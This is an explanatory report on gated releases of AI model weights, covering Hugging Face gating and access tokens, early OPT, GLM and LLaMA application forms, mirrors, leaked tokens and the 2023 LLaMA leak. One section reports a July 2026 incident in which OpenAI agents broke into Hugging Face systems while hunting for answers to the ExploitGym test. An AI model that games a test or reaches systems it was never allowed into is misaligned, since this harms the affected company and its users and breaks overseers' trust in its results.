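# Gated downloads of AI model weights and how often restricted releases leak

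## What is a gated weight download?

A gated weight download is a way of releasing an artificial intelligence model in which people can copy the model's files to their own machines only after they fill in a form, accept terms or get approval. Meta has released its Llama language models this way. Apertus, a public project led by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, has done the same with its own models.

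A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Every answer the model gives comes from arithmetic on these numbers, so a copy of the weights is for most purposes a copy of the model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large expert review, but their weights are stored as ordinary computer files. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger Apertus model, which has about 70 billion weights, takes up 132 GB without the data that only training needs, small enough to fit on a cheap external drive.

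Using downloaded weights requires hardware that can run them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B, a very large Meta model, takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, or roughly $200,000 of hardware, even when the model is quantised, meaning its weights are stored at reduced precision. Much smaller models run on a personal computer. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) and remove its safeguards without the developer's involvement. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing.

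### Servers, gates and open downloads

Most people who use a leading model never handle its weights. They use a website or app that sends their text to the company's servers, where the model runs. Toh and Jain note that a company hosting a model can monitor usage, limit how fast users send requests, look for unusual activity, cut off accounts, improve the safeguards, investigate abuse, or shut the model down.

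Unrestricted downloads are at the other end. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI put the weights of its gpt-oss models on Hugging Face, the best-known model hub (a website that hosts models for download), under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows modification, redistribution and commercial use. A gated download provides the same sort of file and differs only in requiring a check first.

| | Company's servers | Gated download | Unrestricted download |
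|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Account holders | People who meet the gate's conditions | Anyone |
| Where the weights sit | With the company | With every approved user | With anyone who wants them |
| What the developer can see | Requests and answers | Which accounts got access | At most, a download count |
| Can the developer withdraw access? | Yes, at once | For future downloads only | No, though a hub can remove the page |
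| Can it fix a flaw later? | Yes, for everyone | Only if users fetch the new version | Only if users fetch the new version |

The fourth row matters most. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can release a closed model's weights whenever it likes, but nobody can undo the release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) likewise write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models "come with no undo button". OpenAI warned in its *gpt oss model card* that determined attackers could fine-tune the released models for harm, and that it would then have no way to add protections or revoke access.

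When a host removes a model, many casual malicious users face a significant barrier to getting it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Motivated people can still get the model if somebody has saved or reposted it.

A gate does not fix any of this, because it controls who can download the file, not what they do with it afterwards. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* says that developers can reject a user at any time, even after granting access. Rejection stops the account from downloading the files again but does not remove any copy the user already has.

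A developer can monitor use and revoke access when a model runs on gated servers, but it can do very little of either once someone has downloaded the weights. Toh and Jain are unclear about this difference. They propose three tiers of access for increasingly capable models, place gated downloads in the middle tier, and credit that tier with "monitoring and revocation where gated". But they also write, correctly, that a developer loses each of its controls over any downloaded copy.

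### Where gating sits on the scale of release methods

The usual map of these options comes from Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Irene Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, laid out six levels:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer releases it in steps over time.
3. Hosted: people use it through a website or app.
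4. Cloud or API: other people's programs can send it requests.
5. Downloadable: people can take the weights.
6. Fully open: the training data, code and other components are public as well.

Solaiman treats gating as separate from the six levels of access. A developer can add a gate to hosted, API or downloadable access, but a fully open system, by her definition, cannot have one. The term therefore covers two different arrangements. A gate on a server applies to every request a user makes, while a gate on a download applies only once per recipient, before they get the weights.

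She calls gating a downloadable system "unreliable as a technical mechanism", because researchers share things within their circles and the developer cannot fully monitor whether an approved user lends out a login, shares a screen or sends the weights to a colleague. But she says a gate "still creates barriers to sharing the model", and she counts it as a guardrail. She also points out that the developer still decides who gets access, which adds to the concentration of power that open release is supposed to reduce.

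Both claims can be true, since a gate that fails to stop one determined person may still deter many casual ones. But her argument is about mechanisms, and she doesn't measure how hard the gate is to get past or how long it lasts, so it is hard to say how much protection it provides.

Later writers disagree about whether gated downloads deserve their own category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no row for them in its table of seven access levels, and it lists Llama 4 alongside DeepSeek R1 as a model whose weights are available for download. Tse and colleagues, writing for the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, do list them separately. For models in their middle band of risk, they suggest staged release, access for vetted researchers, or "controlled download for approved users". They argue that such options keep many benefits of openness without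 the full risk of unrestricted release. For controlled downloads, that holds as long as approved users don't share the weights. Their worked example, GLM-5.3, avoids this problem by using staged release. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, wider access and an API followed, and the full weights came out last.

### Three kinds of gate

In a research application, people state who they are and what they want to study, and the developer chooses which applicants get the weights. Meta used this process for its first LLaMA model in early 2023, shortly before the weights leaked.

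With automatic approval, the developer does not choose who gets access. This is the default on Hugging Face when a developer turns on access requests. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, any user gets access as soon as they share their personal information. To get an early research model gated this way, a user logs in, agrees to share their contact details, and can start downloading.

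With manual approval, the developer accepts or rejects each request. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, an applicant named hallowheart asked Meta to reopen a rejected request for SAM 3, an image model, or its successor SAM 3.1. The applicant gave an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology and a non-commercial robotics project as the purpose. Manual approval differs only slightly from a research application, which requires applicants to make a case for their research rather than only supply some details and wait.

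To an applicant, manual approval can look much like automatic approval. Intel's *How to Enable Hugging Face* tells readers requesting Llama 2 to open the form, read the licence, fill in their details, tick a box and submit, then expect an approval email within one working day. But in *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user complained of waiting "a while" for access to several Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models. A reply in another thread, *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, explained that Meta's employees make these decisions without Hugging Face's involvement.

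Gated models make up a small share of downloads and barely existed before 2023. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's download history up to August 2025 and labelled the most popular models by hand. Models whose users only had to accept conditions made up 1.0% of downloads in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. Models whose users also had to provide information about themselves made up another 1.2% in 2025. These figures probably understate how often gated models are downloaded, because downloads of ungated copies uploaded by others would not count as gated.

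### Leaks and ungated mirrors

A leak is the publication of restricted weights without the developer's permission. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered as a hosted model in 2022. Its weights leaked 12 days later, before their planned release.

An ungated mirror is a copy of gated weights posted where people can download it without approval, whether or not the licence allows this. A leak of gated weights creates an ungated mirror, but many mirrors don't come from leaks. When the forum user above complained about the wait for Llama, the first person to reply openly suggested looking for an ungated version, such as those uploaded by unsloth.

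Xu and colleagues distribute the Apertus models behind a gate but under Apache 2.0, the same permissive licence as gpt-oss. Anyone who gets access may therefore repost the weights without a gate, provided they follow the licence's conditions. Models often spread through reposting. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mostly repackage other people's models, for example as quantised copies, accounted for over 22% of downloads in the most recent year they studied.

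Some developers permit mirrors in advance, so counting every mirror as a leak would overstate how often developers lose control of their weights. But counting only leaks would overlook that a person the gate would have refused can get the weights from a lawful mirror as easily as from a stolen file. Theft from a developer's own systems is a separate category. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no confirmed, publicly documented case of it was known as of December 2025.

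### What a gate is for

Developers gate model weights for several reasons, and each reason needs its own test of whether the gate works, because a public copy of the weights can defeat one purpose while barely affecting another.

The most demanding aim of gating is to screen out misuse. Solaiman describes gating as a selective process for blocking "high risk or out-of-scope use cases". It achieves this only if the people a developer would turn away don't get a working copy. Once a single copy is public, anyone willing to look for it can get the weights, and the only remaining protection is that most people won't look.

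Some licences permit study and forbid commercial use, as Solaiman and colleagues note. A leak undermines this kind of restriction somewhat less, because a company with customers and lawyers has reason to avoid a leaked model even when it is easy to download. The relevant measure here is therefore unlicensed commercial use rather than the number of leaked copies. The threat of a lawsuit is much weaker against users who are hard to sue. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work, which Meta's licence expressly prohibits.

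The Apertus gate exists to record that each user has agreed to the acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, and to let the project send updates to deployers. It can't keep the weights scarce, since people can skip the agreement by downloading from a mirror, but the record is still valid for the users who did agree. A gate like this succeeds if the project can show who accepted the terms and if its notices reach the people running the model.

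Knowing who the users are is harder. Toh and Jain want someone identifiable to be accountable for a model's use as its capability rises. That requires the details on the form to be true and most of the actual users to have obtained the weights through the gate. A list of usernames and email addresses may meet neither condition.

Some gates exist because of sanctions or regional law. Solaiman and colleagues describe restrictions by age, country or region, which a developer can apply through a gate or by blocking internet addresses from certain places. They warn that checking eligibility raises privacy problems and that regional blocks can deny whole populations the benefits. A mirror can easily make the model available in a blocked country. The gate has then failed if its purpose was to keep the model out of that country, but it may still have succeeded if its purpose was only to stop the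 developer itself from supplying the file to people it was not allowed to supply.

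## How did application forms for language model weights work from 2022 to 2024?

In 2022, people who wanted the weights of a large language model often had to persuade the developer that they were serious researchers, but by 2024 they mostly had to accept a licence. Meta screened applicants by hand for OPT-175B in May 2022, then dropped most of the screening with Llama 2 in July 2023. GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Meta's first LLaMA came out between those two releases.

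### OPT-175B

Meta built OPT-175B to try to reproduce GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights that outsiders could use only through a paid service. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) argued that only a few rich laboratories had full access to models of this size, which made it hard for others to study how the models work and why they fail.

Meta opened applications for the OPT-175B weights on 3 May 2022. According to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), the weights were available to academic researchers; people affiliated with organisations in government, civil society and academia; and industrial research laboratories. Meta limited use to non-commercial research to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

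Twelve weeks later, Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022) described how the company handled requests. Meta gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, had an email address at an academic institution or industrial research laboratory, and described their planned research at length. Staff then checked each form by hand for consistency and accuracy, and successful applicants received a download link. These checks can identify working researchers but can't establish how they will use the weights.

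By 26 July 2022, more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for access. Meta had approved 668 "entities" in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial laboratories, or about one approval for every seven requests. The acceptance rate is unknown because Meta didn't report how many of the other requests it had refused and how many were still waiting. Several people from one university may also have applied separately. The queue was growing, since Meta received about 375 requests a week and approved about 56. Approving all 4,500 at that pace would have taken about a year and a half.

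Applicants also had to accept Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022), which allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited military, nuclear, surveillance and biometric uses. The licence did not bar people who work in those fields, although *GPT-Free*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that military researchers and people who work with biometric or surveillance data could not have the model. Meta could end the licence at any time by giving notice, and users agreed to cover Meta's losses from any claims over their use of the model.

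The licence was less strict about passing the weights on. It described the permission as personal and prohibited sublicensing, but it let users distribute the software for non-commercial research and required them to include a copy of the licence. A recipient could reasonably have read this as permission to give the weights to a colleague who had never filled in the form.

Meta also released smaller OPT models, with up to 30 billion weights at launch, to anyone who wanted them. These had the same licence as the largest model, so the application form's only effect was to let Meta choose who got that model.

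Zhang and colleagues wanted that choice because they considered the technology "premature for commercial deployment" and hoped that a research-only release would get people to measure the model's limitations first. They also wanted to spare others the carbon emissions from training a similar model, which they estimated at 75 tonnes for OPT-175B and 500 for GPT-3. That is a good reason to share the weights, but it applies equally to an unrestricted download.

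Meta had good reason to be cautious with OPT-175B. Zhang and colleagues found that it readily produced toxic text and that prompts designed to provoke such text were trivial to find. They didn't apply known methods of reducing toxic output because they wanted to replicate GPT-3, so the form and the licence were the main safeguards. Yet Meta released the smaller models, trained on the same data, without a form. It must have thought either that size made a large difference to the risk or that researchers' need for some ungated models outweighed it.

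### GLM-130B

GLM-130B, a model for English and Chinese, followed in August 2022. Its developers at Tsinghua University's Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) were much less comfortable with restricting access, and had set out to build a model that "anyone, anywhere can download". *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the weights as publicly accessible and argues against restricting language models to prevent harm. It says that only governments and large corporations can afford to train such models, and that nothing guarantees they will use them well. It also argues that outsiders need the weights to study the dangers and build defences, such as tools that detect machine-written text.

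But the project still had a form. The "Download Model" link on its front page led to a Google form, according to a copy of the page kept by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The project's *GLM-130B* repository has no information about who read the answers, what they were looking for or how long they took. Its instructions cover downloading all 60 parts, joining them into one archive and extracting a model of up to 260 GB.

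*The GLM-130B License* is much shorter than Meta's, but it likewise permits only non-commercial research and prohibits military and illegal uses. Users also agree not to do anything that may undermine China's national security and unity. Disputes go to a court in Beijing, whereas under Meta's licence they went to courts in San Mateo County, California.

The project's leader, Jie Tang, later reported in *ChatGLM*, an undated set of slides, that more than 1,000 institutions in 69 countries had asked to use the model. They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Stanford, Huawei and China Construction Bank. The figure counts requests, not approvals, so it can't be compared with Meta's 668. The requests suggest that a non-commercial licence didn't put off large companies, many of which have research departments.

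Developers could learn from these requests which institutions were interested in a model and what they planned to do with it. Meta AI published a list of the topics in its OPT-175B requests, from protein design to the moderation of online platforms. It titled them applications of the model, although they were uses that people had proposed in their requests.

Tang also reported more than a million downloads of ChatGLM-6B, a much smaller model that the same group released in March 2023 and that anyone could copy from Hugging Face with one command. There would have been a large gap in downloads even if GLM-130B had not required a form, because ChatGLM-6B could chat and ran on 6 GB of memory, while GLM-130B needed at least four high-end graphics cards.

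Another large model of 2022 came with rules on use but did not require applicants to be vetted. *BLOOM* (2022) describes a multilingual model with 176 billion weights, whose makers wanted to balance unrestricted access with responsible use. They put 13 restrictions on use into the licence and offered the model free of charge to anyone who complied. Llama 2 later came close to this approach, though Meta kept the application form.

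### LLaMA

When Meta AI released LLaMA in February 2023, it reused its access wording from OPT-175B almost unchanged. It would grant access "on a case-by-case basis to academic researchers", to "those affiliated with organizations in government, civil society, and academia", and to "industry research laboratories around the world". As before, the licence was non-commercial and the stated purpose was to maintain integrity and prevent misuse. The research paper included a link to apply.

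The new words "case-by-case" made it explicit that members of the listed groups could apply for the weights but weren't entitled to them.

The bigger change was that Meta began requiring an application form for smaller models. Meta advertised that its code could run OPT-175B on "only" 16 Nvidia V100 processors, but few people outside a laboratory had that many. The OPT models that ordinary users could run had no form. LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights, and Meta restricted all of them. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported that the 13-billion-weight version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and ran on a single V100.

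This made LLaMA far more useful to people without a laboratory, but it also removed a barrier to unauthorized use. Anyone who obtained OPT-175B without permission still needed a server to run it. For the smaller LLaMA models, the application form was almost the only obstacle, and the weights leaked soon after release.

Describing these models as "open" can hide the restrictions on them. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) calls LLaMA a series of open-source models, even though users needed Meta's approval and couldn't use them commercially.

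### Llama 2 and Llama 3

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for both research and commercial use (*Llama 2*, 2023), so companies no longer had to present themselves as research laboratories. Applicants still had to fill in a form, but it mainly recorded some details about them and their acceptance of the licence. They did not have to supply publications or a research plan.

Meta's argument about safety had also reversed. In 2022 its researchers wanted the models' limitations studied before commercial use. *Llama 2* argued that an open approach would draw on the ingenuity of the whole AI community, that collaboration would make the models "better and safer", and that open release would let small businesses build on models they couldn't afford to train. Meta gave everyone a guide to responsible use and sample code for basic safety measures on the model's inputs and outputs, instead of choosing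 careful recipients. Each recipient decided whether to use the guide and code.

Meta still judged some cases individually. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites researchers, academic institutions, government agencies and others to send a detailed request if the licence or acceptable use policy prohibits what they want to do, or if they aren't sure whether it does. The same kinds of applicants had to make a case to get the first LLaMA weights at all, but now had to make one only if they wanted an exception.

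People could request Llama 2 through Hugging Face as well as from Meta. One form on Hugging Face warned applicants that they wouldn't be approved unless the email address on their Hugging Face account matched the one they had given on Meta's website. This check only compared the two addresses, so a person could pass it with any address they controlled, whether or not it belonged to an institution.

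Meta kept the arrangement when it released Llama 3 in April 2024. Approval wasn't always quick, even though there was little left to assess. QingChengOneLine's discussion thread, *I have submitted the request, why hasn't it been approved yet?*, drew dozens of replies, mostly from people who were also waiting. One user reported approval in about an hour and a half, and another in about four days, including a weekend. People who were approved immediately had no reason to join the discussion, so the typical wait may have been much shorter.

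The application forms for GLM models changed in a similar way. The form for GLM-130B was for researchers, and the model's licence excluded commercial use. Under the licence for the later GLM-4-9B, Zhipu AI, the company behind GLM, lets academic researchers use the model for free and asks commercial users to register through a form.

| Release | Who could get the weights | What applicants provided | Who decided | Commercial use | Reported requests or waits |
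|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, May 2022 | Researchers in academia, government, civil society and industry | Ideally publications, an institutional email address and a detailed plan | Meta staff, by hand | No | Over 4,500 requests and 668 approvals in 12 weeks |
| GLM-130B, August 2022 | Non-commercial researchers | Answers to a Google form | Not stated in the repository | No | Requests from over 1,000 institutions |
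| LLaMA, February 2023 | The same groups as OPT-175B | An application linked from the paper | Meta, case by case | No | None given at launch |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | People and companies that accepted the licence | Contact details and acceptance of the licence | Meta | Yes | — |
| Llama 3, April 2024 | People and companies that accepted the licence | Contact details and acceptance of the licence | Meta | Yes | 1.5 hours and about four days, from two users |

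### Objections to the forms

The early forms favoured people whom institutions had already recognised. Meta's priorities for OPT-175B put independent researchers and students without publications last among thousands of requests. This conflicted with Zhang and colleagues' hope that the release would "bring more voices to the table". Meta needed some way to order the requests, and publications and email addresses are quick to check. But they reflect a person's standing, which is at best a rough guide to whether that person will misuse or share a model.

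Zeng and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that the organisations with the most resources may be the ones that do harm. If so, a form that favours established institutions uses the wrong criterion. This is a strong argument for giving critics and independent researchers access, but a weaker one against having any form, since a developer could write one that admits them.

Applicants complained mostly about getting no reply. One person who applied for OPT-175B with a Nanjing University email address wrote publicly that more than a week had passed without an acknowledgement. Others were rejected quickly without being given a reason. In *Ask for Permission*, alizare95 described applying for a different gated model with an institutional address and being turned down within hours, with no idea why.

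A handful of complaints can't show how common such treatment was, and neither can Meta's figures for OPT-175B. Universities and industrial laboratories made up about 380 of the 668 approved entities, but Meta didn't say who the other 290 or so were, or give the same breakdown for everyone who applied. Without the breakdown of applicants, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had favoured well-known institutions or had received more requests from them.

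Applicants for Llama 2 no longer needed publications or a research employer, which largely resolved the complaint about favouritism. Meta could still take days to answer an application and could still reject it.

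## How does a gated repository work?

Any developer on Hugging Face can gate a model's files, and Llama's repositories on the site use this feature. The developer sets the conditions, and Hugging Face's servers block downloads by accounts that haven't met them. Hugging Face, which says it now hosts over three million models, checks very little about the people behind the accounts.

### Setting up the gate

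Models on Hugging Face are not gated by default. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the developer turns on access requests with a button on the model's settings page. Approval is automatic unless the developer changes it to manual. With manual approval, the developer can get an email about new requests as they arrive or once a day, and can give access to people who never requested it.

The standard form shares only the applicant's username and email address with the developer. Developers can add text boxes, tick boxes, date fields, a list of countries and menus. In Hugging Face's example, applicants enter their company and country, choose research, education or another purpose, and tick a box agreeing to non-commercial use. With automatic approval, nobody has to read these answers before the applicant gets the files. The developer may still find them useful later, for example to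 learn which industries are interested in the model.

Manual approval can mean that an employee reads each application or that a program applies a simple rule. A developer can collect applications on its own website and have a script approve the matching Hugging Face accounts. Hugging Face gives Meta's initial release of Llama 2 as an example of handling requests on an outside site, and says some developers use scripts to grant access once a user has paid.

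Organisations on a paid plan can also put several models behind a single gate. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* explains that one approval gives a user access to every model and dataset in the collection, including any the developer adds later. This saves applicants from repeated waits. But if the developer adds a more capable model, everyone already approved can download it too, unless the developer removes them from the list.

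By default, a developer's own staff can access its gated repositories without requesting permission. In 2026, Hugging Face's *Document org-member gating option for gated repos* added instructions for making staff request access like anyone else. Even with this option on, administrators and the person who created the repository keep direct access.

### What the hub checks about applicants

To request access, an applicant logs in, opens the model's page in a browser and clicks to agree. The only identity check appears to be the one for opening an account. According to a University of Virginia guide, new users sign up with an email address or a GitHub account and then verify their email address. Hugging Face's instructions for gated models don't mention identity documents or proof of employment.

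| Information | Where it comes from | What the hub checks |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | The user's account | That the user controls the inbox |
| Full name | The user's profile | No check described |
| Employer, country and purpose | The developer's form | No check described |
| Location | The internet connection | Only whether it is in the EU, if the developer has blocked EU users |

A verified email address shows that someone can read messages sent to it, but it could be a free address created the same day. Hugging Face doesn't let rejected users request the same model again, but the rejection applies to an account, so a person could presumably open another account with a different email address and try again.

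Developers whose licences don't allow distribution in the European Union can block EU users with one extra setting, which works only on gated models. The hub determines a user's location from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Users can get around this check with a virtual private network, which routes their connection through another country.

Some research data hubs use similar gates, and at least one checks more. EBRAINS, a European platform for brain research, emails applicants a data use agreement and a link. According to EBRAINS's *Human Data Gateway*, clicking the link accepts the agreement and proves that the applicant has access to the email account. This check is about as strong as Hugging Face's, but it links the proof of email access to the agreement.

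PhysioNet, which hosts medical research data, goes further for some of its restricted datasets. According to its *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program*, PhysioNet blocks users by affiliation as well as IP address to comply with a US rule that took effect in April 2025. The rule covers China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Checking affiliations can catch someone who works for an institution in one of these countries but connects from elsewhere, as long as PhysioNet knows their real employer. Developers on Hugging Face can ask users for their employer on the form, but they have to check the answer themselves.

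### The check at download

Approval gives an account permission to download, and the hub checks that permission when the user tries to get the files. In a browser, being logged in is enough. A program has to send an access token, which works like a password. Users create these tokens in their account settings.

Hugging Face's *Authentication and Authorization* describes how this works in the hub's Xet storage system:

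1. The user's program sends the access token to the hub, along with the name of the repository and the version it wants.
2. The hub checks whether the token gives permission to read that repository.
3. If it does, the hub sends back a temporary token and the address of a storage server.
4. The program uses the temporary token to download the files, and requests a new one when it expires.

The temporary token works only for that version of that repository. If the user's own token is missing or invalid, the hub returns a 401 error. If the token is valid but lacks the necessary permission, the hub returns a 403.

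A user in *Cannot download models*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, got the second error while trying to download the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. According to the message, the model's authors had rejected the request. The user had apparently created a token with every available permission, but that didn't help, because a token can only open what its owner's account can.

This check is effective at keeping unapproved accounts away from the developer's own copy of the files, but it doesn't protect other copies, including ungated mirrors on the same hub.

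### What developers can see and undo

Developers can see separate lists of pending, accepted and rejected accounts. They can also export a report with each user's username, full name, email address, request status and request time. The report shows who has permission to download the model, but not who has used it.

Hugging Face keeps download data separate from the record of who has access. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, organisations on its paid plans can see daily download counts for each of their models. Data on individual download requests is available only as an add-on to the Enterprise Plus plan, and it identifies logged-in users only by a scrambled code that the developer can't turn back into a username. A developer may therefore know that 500 named accounts have access and how many downloads took place, but not which of the 500 have the weights.

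The names can also be misleading, because Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not organisations. In principle, every employee who wants a gated model has to request it separately. But Hugging Face's *User access tokens* recommends that one employee request access and create a token for the company's software to use. This is safer than sharing a password, since the token can be limited to one model, but the developer sees only that employee's name even though the whole company may be using the model.

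A user whom a developer removes from a gated model's access list may still have copies of the model on other companies' servers. Exoscale, a cloud provider that runs models for customers, needs a customer's token only when it first imports a gated model. After that it uses its own stored copy, so removing the customer from the list on Hugging Face wouldn't stop the model from running.

Meta's own website gives approved applicants a download link that expires, so Meta doesn't need to remove anyone. But expiry, like removal on Hugging Face, only prevents later downloads.

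Two gates for the same model can also produce contradictory decisions. In *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face*, Shao described being approved on Meta's site but still having no access on Hugging Face. Another user replied that the two approvals seemed independent. The reply in *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com* suggested that Meta's staff had reached a different decision the second time. Rejecting someone on Hugging Face achieves little if they can already download the model from Meta.

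### How common gating is

Longpre and colleagues write that gating is "on the rise" and that gated models made up over 3.6% of all downloads on Hugging Face in 2025. That figure includes models whose users only had to accept conditions and models whose users also had to share information.

The rise depends on which years one compares. Longpre and colleagues compared 2025 with all earlier years together and found that the share was 1.2 times as high for models that only required users to accept conditions and 1.7 times as high for models that also required information. But both shares were 0.0% through 2022, which lowers the average for the earlier period. Between 2024 and 2025, the share for models with only conditions to accept, the main form of gating, fell from 3.3% to 2.4%.

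The figures also describe only popular models. Longpre and colleagues had download records for 851,000 models, which covered 97.6% of all downloads, but they recorded gating only for the 200 most downloaded models from each of 265 weeks. This sample came to 2,875 different models and 49.6% of downloads, and annotators labelled each model by hand. Gates could be more or less common among the hundreds of thousands of models outside the sample.

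Even within the sample, the annotators may have missed gates that developers had removed before the annotators looked at the page. Hugging Face says developers commonly gate early research models before releasing them more widely. A model that had already lost its gate would probably have counted as ungated, even for downloads made while it was gated.

Automatic downloads also make the shares harder to interpret. Longpre and colleagues found that software kept downloading old models that hardly anyone was using. For example, one program downloads OPT-125M, a small relative of Meta's OPT-175B, in its routine tests. The researchers counted only one download per user per day to limit this effect, but a share of downloads is still a rough guide to how many people use gated models.

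### Exposed access tokens

Anyone who steals an access token can download whatever that token can open, including gated models. Programmers often expose tokens by accidentally publishing code that contains them.

Lanyado (2023), a researcher at the security company Lasso, reported finding 1,681 working tokens in public material on GitHub and Hugging Face in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*. The tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google, and to more than 10,000 private models.

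Private models are more sensitive than gated ones, since their owners haven't offered them to the public. Lanyado didn't count gated models separately, but the exposed tokens gave full access to Meta's Llama 2 repositories. Anyone who found the right token could have downloaded Llama 2 without filling in the form.

How much a stolen token matters depends on the type of gate. If approval is automatic, the thief gains little, because they could get the same files in a minute with a new email address. If the developer vets applicants, the token lets the thief skip the vetting, and any record of the download points to the token's owner.

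Tokens that can change a repository are more dangerous. Lanyado found 655 users with such tokens, including 77 whose tokens could change organisations' repositories, and demonstrated the risk by creating a model page named "test" under Meta's Llama account. According to Hugging Face, developers' scripts use this kind of token to list and approve access requests. A stranger with a leaked token could therefore see who had applied and approve other accounts' requests.

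Meta, Google, Microsoft and others revoked their tokens the same day Lanyado told them. Hugging Face had also announced that an old type of organisation token was no longer in use, but Lanyado found that it could still download private models. Hugging Face fixed this after Lanyado reported it.

Tokens have continued to leak since then. GitGuardian, a company that looks for exposed passwords and keys, counted over 130,000 leaks of Hugging Face tokens on public GitHub pages in 2025, about the same as in 2024. This count isn't directly comparable with Lanyado's, which included only tokens that still worked, because it may include tokens that their owners had already cancelled.

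AI companies make the same mistake. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) reports that the security firm Wiz found that 65% of the companies on Forbes magazine's list of 50 leading private AI firms had leaked passwords, keys or similar secrets. TechRepublic's *AI Giants Accidentally Leaking Secrets on GitHub* adds that one unnamed company's Hugging Face token gave access to about 1,000 private models.

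Lanyado recommended that Hugging Face constantly scan for exposed tokens and revoke them. Hugging Face now lets anyone who finds a token revoke it, and accepts tokens in batches from automated scanners. The owner gets an email and has to create a new token. Revocation can shorten how long a leaked token is useful, but it can't recover anything already downloaded.

### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called it an "accidental cyberattack". According to Fortune (2026), the agents were trying to pass a test called ExploitGym and were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers. They don't seem to have been looking for model weights.

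Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials that the company's services used. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, but was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data. It recommended that users replace their access tokens as a precaution.

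Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't list gated weights among the things the agents reached, but it doesn't rule out that they reached them. The company's reassurance was about tampering, and an intruder can copy a file without changing it. The company also didn't specify what the stolen credentials could open.

A gate offers little protection against someone who breaks into the hub's own systems, because it only controls requests made through the hub's normal download service, which the intruder may not need to use. Developers who put gated weights on a hub therefore rely on the hub's security as well as their own decisions about whom to approve. A serious breach of the hub could expose gated models from many developers at once, while a leaked token usually exposes only the models that one account can open.

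## What happened when LLaMA leaked in 2023?

About a week after Meta announced LLaMA, somebody with a working download link from the company copied the weights and shared them publicly.

### From announcement to torrent

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and took applications for the weights through a Google form. On 1 March, a user on the project's GitHub page asked whether Meta had approved anyone yet. By about 04:00 UTC on 2 March, people there were asking for help with downloading and running the weights, so Meta had begun sending them out.

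The leak came about 12 hours later. A user called llamanon posted a torrent in a chatbot thread on the anonymous forum 4chan at around 9:45 pm Indian time on 2 March, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*. Torrents let people download large files from each other's computers, so no single host can remove them.

The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to 3 March, a Friday, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* also gives the day as Friday. However, 2 March looks right, because a GitHub user asked Meta to add the torrent to its page at 23:05 UTC that day. Access therefore stayed restricted for six days after the announcement, but perhaps for only half a day after the first downloads. Some recipients may have had the weights earlier without posting about it.

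The GitHub request was a pull request, a proposed change that a project's owners can accept or refuse. Its title was "Save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", apparently a joke about the application form. 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked* attributed it to the leaker, but anyone who had seen the 4chan post could have opened it. On 4 March, another pull request offered copies on Hugging Face because the torrent was slow.

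For a few hours, the fastest way to get LLaMA was to download it directly from Meta. While waiting for the torrent, Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, looked through the files that had already arrived and found the leaker's own download link, which still worked. Under the name shawwn, he published a script in *llama-dl* that used the link to download all four sizes of the model, 219 GB in total. This took under 20 minutes, compared with about six hours by torrent.

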